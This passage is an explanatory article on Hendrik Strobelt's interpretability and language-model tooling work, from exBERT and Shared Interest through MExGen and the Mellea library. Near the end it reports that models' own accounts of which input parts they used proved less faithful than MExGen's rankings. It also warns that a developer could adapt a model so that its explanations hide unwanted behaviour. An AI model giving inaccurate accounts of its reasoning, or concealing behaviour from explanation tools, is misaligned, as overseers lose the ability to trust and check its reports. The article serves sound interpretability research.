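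*exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2020) combines two displays. The attention view prints the sentence twice, in two columns, and draws curves from each token to the tokens it attends to. The user picks a layer and one or more heads, and can hover over a token to see what the model would predict there. Models often put a lot of attention on special marker tokens that carry little meaning, so the user can hide these tokens and rescale the remaining attention.

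The corpus view reuses the idea behind LSTMVis's search for similar states. exBERT runs a collection of texts through the model in advance, stores the internal representation of every token, and labels each token with its part of speech and grammatical role. When the user selects a token, it finds the 50 tokens with the most similar representations and charts their labels. The user can search by the representation at the end of a layer or by the output of selected heads.

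One example is about a girl who "ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city". The user hides "escape" from BERT and compares the model's representation of the missing word, layer by layer, with words in *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. In the first layer, the nearest matches are punctuation and words like "the", so the representation contains nothing useful yet. At layer 6 it still doesn't resemble a verb, but by layer 9 it clearly does. The combined output of the heads matches verbs several layers earlier, which suggests that the heads collect evidence that the word is a verb before that evidence dominates the token's own representation.

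The exact layer is uncertain, because in an earlier version of the paper, Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) put the change at layer 6 for the same sentence. They also looked for a single head that links the missing verb to its object, "din", but found none. Two heads together came closest, though even they sometimes confused objects with articles and similar words. As with the image networks, the easiest unit to select wasn't always the meaningful one.

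### Whether attention explains a prediction

Thick curves between words do not necessarily show the reasons for a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention weights on a range of language tasks and found that they often had no correlation with other measures of how much each input word mattered. They could also find very different weights that led to equivalent predictions, which makes it hard to regard any one set as the explanation.

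Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on what counts as one. The alternative weights could be found, but they performed poorly in a simple diagnostic test, so their existence didn't prove that the learned weights were useless. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued, more practically, that developers who want to know which input words mattered most should use saliency methods, which are designed to measure that.

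exBERT's developers knew of the dispute and warned against relying on attention alone. Their corpus search meets part of the objection. Attention weights show how much a head takes from each position but not what it takes. The search by head uses the head's output, which depends on both, and so gives the user some idea of what information the head passed on. It doesn't show whether later layers used that information.

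The exBERT paper gives an example of the problem. Given "The man visited the nurse and told", GPT-2 assigned 90 percent probability to "her" as the next word and 6 percent to "him". With "doctor" in place of "nurse", "him" rose to 68 percent and "her" fell to 18 percent. Changing the input revealed the gender bias, but the attention patterns in the last three layers looked the same for both sentences.

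Hoover and colleagues presented exBERT as a way to form hypotheses, since 50 neighbors of one token may not represent how a head behaves in general. They recommended then testing these hypotheses statistically on more data.

### LMdiff and associative memory

LMdiff, from 2021, compares two models' predictions rather than their internal representations. It suits pairs such as a model before and after additional training, or a large model and a compressed copy. Both models process the same text, and at each position the tool compares the probability and rank they gave to the token that actually comes next. This extends GLTR's method from one model to two. The models must divide text into the same tokens so that their predictions can be compared position by position.

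If the original model ranks the next token first with a probability of 0.40, while the compressed copy ranks it ninth with a probability of 0.05, the user can see that the copy has lost something at this word, even if the two models have similar average scores. LMdiff can also search a large body of text for the passages on which the models differ most. The comparison shows where the models disagree but not which internal change is responsible.

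A single text is also only one of many that a model might produce. Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Unsaid*, cite LMdiff as a forerunner of their tool TreeTracer, which compares hundreds of generated continuations. TreeTracer takes a prompt such as "She decided to work as", replaces "She" with names from a chosen group, and merges the results into a tree of likely wordings. Users can compare the trees for, say, male and female names. In case studies, this revealed differences in models' pronoun use that a single output would have hidden. However, the tool leaves out rare sentence structures to keep the tree readable. *LLMbench* (2026) focuses more on individual texts, showing two models' responses to the same prompt side by side with their token probabilities, for example from Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

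Hoover and Strobelt later worked with Dmitry Krotov and others on associative memories, networks that recover a stored pattern from a damaged one by gradually lowering a quantity called energy. Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, built a transformer on this principle that can fill in missing parts of images. Hoover, Strobelt and colleagues (2023), in *Memory in Plain Sight*, argued that the way diffusion models generate images, by removing noise step by step, closely resembles memory retrieval. Hoover, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Associative Memory Through the Lens of Random Features*, showed how to add memories to such a network without adding parameters, though retrieval is then approximate.

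### From single units to learned features

Researchers have continued to study single units since GAN Dissection and exBERT, but they no longer assume that a unit has to be one neuron or one channel. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any single number that can be computed from a network's input and might have a meaning of its own. This includes neurons, weighted combinations of neurons, and features found by a sparse autoencoder.

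The main reason for the change is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal state *x* as a longer list *z* in which few entries are active at once, and then to reconstruct the state from that list:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrices W and offsets b are learned, f typically sets negative values to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used autoencoders that turn 2,304 numbers per token from a small version of Google's Gemma 2 into 16,384 features. Ideally, "duck" and "yellow", which might share a neuron, will each get their own feature.

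In ConceptViz, the user types in a concept and the tool suggests a layer and features that seem to match. The user then reads passages that activate a feature, tries new sentences, and finally strengthens or weakens the feature to see whether the model's output changes as expected. Bau and colleagues had followed much the same order with image units, first looking for a match and then intervening to test it.

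Learned features are still hard to interpret because, as Li and colleagues point out, they don't automatically correspond to human concepts, and there are far too many to check by hand. The automatic descriptions that ConceptViz relies on can also be wrong, so it includes the final test.

Other recent tools work with a model's whole internal state at a given layer and token. *PatchLens*, by Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), translates each state into the words closest to it and arranges them in a grid. The user can drag a state from one prompt into another. For instance, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but answers "Paris" after the user moves in a state from the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The grid shows what information is present, and the changed answer shows that the transferred state was enough to alter the output in this case.

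Lincroft and colleagues designed PatchLens for people without a background in machine learning research. In a study of 61 such people, they compared it with Transformer Explainer, an established teaching tool, and found no clear difference in what people learned. PatchLens led more people to explore on their own. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 people who used Transformer Explainer.

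## Recent work and public views

Most of Strobelt's early tools show people what a model has done. Since 2019 he and his co-authors have also argued in papers that people should be able to step in while a model is still working. He discusses his views in two interviews, one with IBM Research and one with TU Dresden.

### Collaborative semantic inference

Seq2Seq-Vis let users force a word into a translation, mainly to find out where a finished model had gone wrong. In *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference* (2019), joint first authors Gehrmann and Strobelt and their colleagues proposed designing the model and the interface together, so that users could see and change intermediate steps as part of their normal work. They were concerned that people who receive only a finished output lose control of the process and must either trust the result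 or redo it by hand.

They call the intermediate choice that a user can see and change a "hook", and compare it to a lever at a railway junction. Someone who sees a train enter and leave the junction can't tell which track it took in between. The position of the lever shows the track, and moving it sends the train the other way. For a model that writes words *y* from an input *x*, with a hook *z*, the probability of the next word is:

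p(y_{t+1} | y_{1:t}, x) = Σ_z p(y_{t+1} | y_{1:t}, x, z) · p(z | y_{1:t}, x)

One network estimates how probable each setting of the hook is, and another predicts the next word for each setting. Suppose a model summarizing an article gives a sentence about an ancient ocean a 70 percent probability of being important. The next word is "ocean" with probability 0.5 if the sentence is important and 0.1 if it isn't. The overall probability of "ocean" is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38, and it drops to 0.1 if the user rules the sentence out. Conversely, if the next word turns out to be "ocean", the probability that the model treated the sentence as important is 0.35/0.38, or about 92 percent.

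The team built a prototype for writing summaries in which each word of the source text has a hook that determines whether the model may copy it. They describe how an imaginary user, Anna, would summarize a news article about water on Mars. Anna asks for three sentences, and the program underlines the passages they draw on. She dislikes the model's next sentence, so she deletes it, switches off the source sentence that influenced it most, and gets a new sentence on a different point. Later she types "The water is", lets the model finish the sentence, and corrects the tense of the verb. The underlining shows which parts of the article her summary leaves out. This also works for sentences she writes herself, because a separate network compares the summary with the source.

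Anna's session shows what the interface can do, but the paper has no study of whether real users write better or faster summaries with it. The hook did improve summaries that the model wrote without human help. Gehrmann and colleagues also reported several limitations. Their first network for working backward was accurate but revealed nothing useful, so they had to train a better one. The prototype has only one kind of hook because more would make training harder and might overwhelm users. The approach doesn't suit bulk processing because a person must attend to every output. It could also nudge people toward whatever the model has learned, and the team called for evaluations that would detect this instead of measuring only speed and accuracy.

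### Shared Interest

People who oversee a model also need to know whether it relies on sensible evidence. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021), with Strobelt as last author, presents a way to measure this. Its subtitle includes the phrase "human-AI alignment", which here means only that a model and a person base a decision on the same parts of the input. In AI safety, alignment usually means making AI systems, including very advanced ones, act as people intend.

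The method starts with a saliency map, which scores each pixel or word by its importance to the model's output. The most important ones form a set S. A second set, G, contains the pixels or words that a person has marked as relevant. Three measures compare the sets:

- Intersection over union, the measure used in GAN Dissection: |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|
- Ground truth coverage, the share of the human evidence that the model used: |G ∩ S| / |G|
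- Saliency coverage, the share of the model's evidence that the person had marked: |G ∩ S| / |S|

Suppose a skin lesion covers 100 pixels. One model relies on 50 pixels, all inside the lesion, and another relies on 200 pixels that include the whole lesion. Intersection over union is 0.5 for both, even though the first model uses only half of the lesion and the second also uses the skin around it. Ground truth coverage and saliency coverage distinguish the two models, because they are 0.5 and 1 for the first and 1 and 0.5 for the second.

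Boggust and colleagues combined the measures with whether the prediction was right, which gave eight patterns:

| Overlap between model and person | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same evidence | Human aligned | Confuser |
| Model uses only part of the human evidence | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| Model uses the human evidence and its surroundings | Context dependent | Context confusion |
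| Little or no overlap | Sufficient context | Distractor |

In one "sufficient context" case, an image classifier recognized a snowmobile by a helmet. In a "distractor" case, it labeled a moped as a church because a church was in the background.

The team spent 30 minutes with a dermatologist, examining a model the team had trained to tell malignant from benign skin lesions. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 82 percent. The dermatologist began to trust the model after seeing cases where it relied on the lesion, but then saw many images in the "sufficient context" and "distractor" groups where it relied on surrounding skin or on artifacts, and said, "I would discard the model." Some of these artifacts appeared only in the benign images, so they worked as a shortcut in this dataset but would fail in a clinic.

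Disagreement with people isn't always a fault, however. The dermatologist was intrigued by cases where the model used skin just outside the lesion, since cancer cells can extend beyond the visible edge. In a second session, a machine learning researcher used the tool on beer reviews he had already studied and found that some of the human annotations were incomplete. These two short sessions with experts show that the patterns can be useful, but not how often they lead to better decisions. If the saliency map misrepresents what the model used, the comparison with human evidence will also be wrong.

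### ICX360 and MExGen

Shared Interest needs someone to mark the relevant evidence in advance, which is rarely practical for long documents. ICX360, an open-source IBM toolkit released in 2025, explains a language model's output by finding the parts of the input that influenced it. In *ICX360*, Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025) credit Strobelt, one of many contributors, with the visualization that highlights text.

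One of the toolkit's methods, CELL, looks for a small change to a prompt that produces a different kind of answer. When it replaced "way" with "price" in "What is the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles?", the model's answer changed from "Airline" to "$1,099". Another method, Token Highlighter, calculates how sensitive a response is to each input token, but it needs access to the model's internals.

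The third method, MExGen, can work with text alone. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, with Strobelt as fourth of eleven authors, describe how it removes parts of the input, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. If the model's probabilities are available, the measure is the average log probability of the original output, given the shortened input. Otherwise, a separate program scores how similar the new output is to the original. In the simplest version, MExGen removes one part at a time:

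importance of a part = score with the full input − score without that part

The paper illustrates this with a short text about Beyoncé and the question of where she was born. With the full text, the model's answer is that she was born and raised in Houston. Without the sentence about Houston, the response is that the answer is not in the text, and the similarity score falls from 1 to 0.01, so the importance of that sentence is 0.99. Removing only the words about her rise to fame doesn't change the answer, so their importance is zero.

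Removing one part at a time can miss evidence that occurs twice, because the model still has the other copy. Two more elaborate versions, C-LIME and L-SHAP, therefore also remove small groups of parts together. Every removal requires another run of the model, which adds up to a lot of computation for long texts. MExGen needs fewer runs because it scores whole sentences first and splits only the most important ones into phrases or words.

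To compare methods, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed parts of the input in the order each method ranked them, until 20 percent of the tokens were gone. The more the output changed, the better the method had identified the parts the model relied on. All three versions of MExGen scored higher than PartitionSHAP, an established method, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The largest gap was in question answering with Llama 3, where MExGen's best version scored 57.0 and PartitionSHAP 38.5. The exception was Flan-UL2 on one set of news articles, where PartitionSHAP led 33.2 to 32.1. The version of MExGen that removes one part at a time still scored 54.9 in the Llama 3 test, so the more elaborate versions added little.

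The team also asked the models themselves to rank the parts of the input. On one set of news articles, IBM's Granite 3.3 scored 9.5 with its own ranking and about 19 with MExGen's. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. On another set of articles, DeepSeek-V3 scored 13.5 with its own ranking, level with the simplest version of MExGen and just below the best version's 14.1. The test somewhat favors MExGen, because MExGen builds its rankings the same way the test scores them, by removing text and measuring the change. Even so, the results are a good reason not to trust a model's account of its own reasons without checking it.

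In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 57 percent thought that explanations based on text similarity reflected the model better, and 35 percent chose those based on log probability. The team's automated tests, however, had led it to recommend log probability where it is available. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measured perceived rather than actual faithfulness.

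They also warn that a developer could adapt a model so that such explanations hide unwanted behavior. They suggest that an outside party produce the explanations, which is feasible because MExGen only sends inputs to the model and reads its replies. Other researchers have begun to use the method. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies it through ICX360 to question answering with models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

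### Mellea

MExGen explains existing outputs. Mellea, an open-source library that Strobelt and Nathan Fulton started at IBM, is meant to catch bad outputs before a program uses them. Fulton's doctoral work was on the mathematical logic used to verify that machines such as cars and planes behave as intended. In their interview with IBM Research, Strobelt said that Fulton wants to build a software system, while he wants Mellea to be intuitive and easy to use.

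A developer who uses Mellea divides a large task into small steps, calling a language model only for the steps that need one and using ordinary code for the rest. Each call then has a short instruction that a smaller model may be able to handle, and the developer can improve each step separately or run several at once.

The library's basic pattern is "instruct, validate, repair". The program sends the model an instruction, checks the response against a list of requirements, and asks the model to repair it if it fails any of them. "By adding specifications, you also define failure," Strobelt said. His example is an email inviting colleagues to an office party, which has to be engaging and no longer than 100 words.

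A line of code can reliably count the words in an email, but judging whether the email is engaging may require a model. In Hugging Face's *Granite Switch 4.1 8B*, a demonstration of Mellea, a small add-on to the model checks each draft, and the model writes new drafts until one passes or it reaches the limit on attempts.

The developer must also decide what the program should do if every attempt fails. One example in an IBM tutorial asks for an email to Olivia in lower-case letters only, which may keep failing because the name begins with a capital. If every attempt fails, the code prints "Expect sub-par result" and returns a draft anyway, so the developer at least knows that something went wrong and can drop the requirement.

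In *Introduction to Generative Computing*, a workshop abstract from December 2025, Fulton and Strobelt argued that many systems for building AI agents hand control to the language model, which makes them hard to debug, maintain and scale. They presented Mellea as a way to give control back to the developer, make faults more predictable and lower running costs. Their argument resembles the one for collaborative semantic inference, except that the person in control is a programmer instead of someone writing a summary.

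Neither the abstract nor the IBM interview gives measurements to support these claims. ICML's *Generative Computing and the Future of AI Software Development*, the abstract of a 2026 talk on the same approach, mentions evidence that small components can match or outperform prompting at lower cost on tasks such as checking constraints and detecting invented facts, but it also gives no figures.

A simple calculation shows how much repeated attempts can achieve. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 10 percent of a model's attempts are wrong, and a checker catches 80 percent of the wrong ones and accepts every correct one. Out of 1,000 first attempts, the checker accepts all 900 correct ones and 20 of the 100 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore 20/920, or about 2.2 percent. In general, if *e* is the error rate and *c* the share of errors that the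 checker catches, the share is:

e(1 − c) / (1 − ec) = 0.02/0.92 ≈ 0.022

The 80 rejected attempts go back to the model. More rounds leave fewer tasks without an accepted answer, but if the model's error rate stays the same, 2.2 percent of accepted answers will still be wrong. A checker that caught 95 percent of errors would lower that to about 0.6 percent.

The calculation assumes that a new attempt is as likely to be right as the first. Some tasks may be beyond the model, so that every attempt is wrong. If the checker judges each attempt independently, the chance that it accepts at least one of five wrong attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, so trying again makes an undetected error more likely. Telling the model what was wrong could work better than a fresh attempt, but the result would still have to pass the checker.

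Fulton said in the interview that a 10 percent failure rate is unacceptable when nobody knows where the failures will occur. In this example, Mellea's pattern would cut the errors to less than a quarter, but the remaining errors would all have passed the check. The method is most convincing where ordinary code can test the requirement, such as a word limit or, in Fulton's example, whether the cases cited in a legal brief exist. Even then, an email that meets both of Strobelt's conditions can give the wrong date for the party.

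### Strobelt's stated views

In the IBM interview, Strobelt mainly argued that language models "need a failure mode", meaning that software should be able to detect when a model hasn't done what was asked. He also thinks small and medium-sized models have a lot of value that developers have yet to exploit. The broader claim that small models can handle most AI tasks comes from the article itself, which cites a team at Stanford.

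He argues for small models partly because each token is cheaper, so a company can make extra calls to check the results and still save money. The saving shrinks with each extra call, and if a small model costs a tenth as much per call as a large one, ten calls use it up. According to the Mellea page on PyPI, a directory of Python software, the tutorial runs on a MacBook with a Granite model of about three billion parameters. IBM develops the Granite models, so it has a commercial interest in small models doing well.

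Strobelt said that the usual design for AI agents can be expensive and that a business doesn't "need a cannon to shoot a bird". He made the same point to Möbius using the image of a sledgehammer and a nut, and called this kind of work "Boring for academics, highly interesting for practitioners." The statement that large AI agents waste resources in many applications is Möbius's wording, not a quotation from Strobelt.

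Strobelt told Möbius that dividing large tasks into smaller ones is a fundamental principle of computer science. Language models complicate this because they bring probabilities into programs that used to give definite results. An earlier model might have answered 2.5 when asked for 1 + 1. Current models rarely make that mistake, he said, but programmers still have to work out how to reduce the uncertainty and verify the result.

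Neither interview contains a statement by Strobelt on catastrophic risks from AI or on its regulation.

Strobelt told IBM that he is excited about future AI applications that could help find cures for diseases or discover "underlying principles of how the world works". His current work includes a project with the Charité hospital in Berlin, which is running preliminary studies on automatically extracting information from doctors' notes for cancer treatment. Möbius reports no results yet. Strobelt is also interested in how Germany could collect health data for research.
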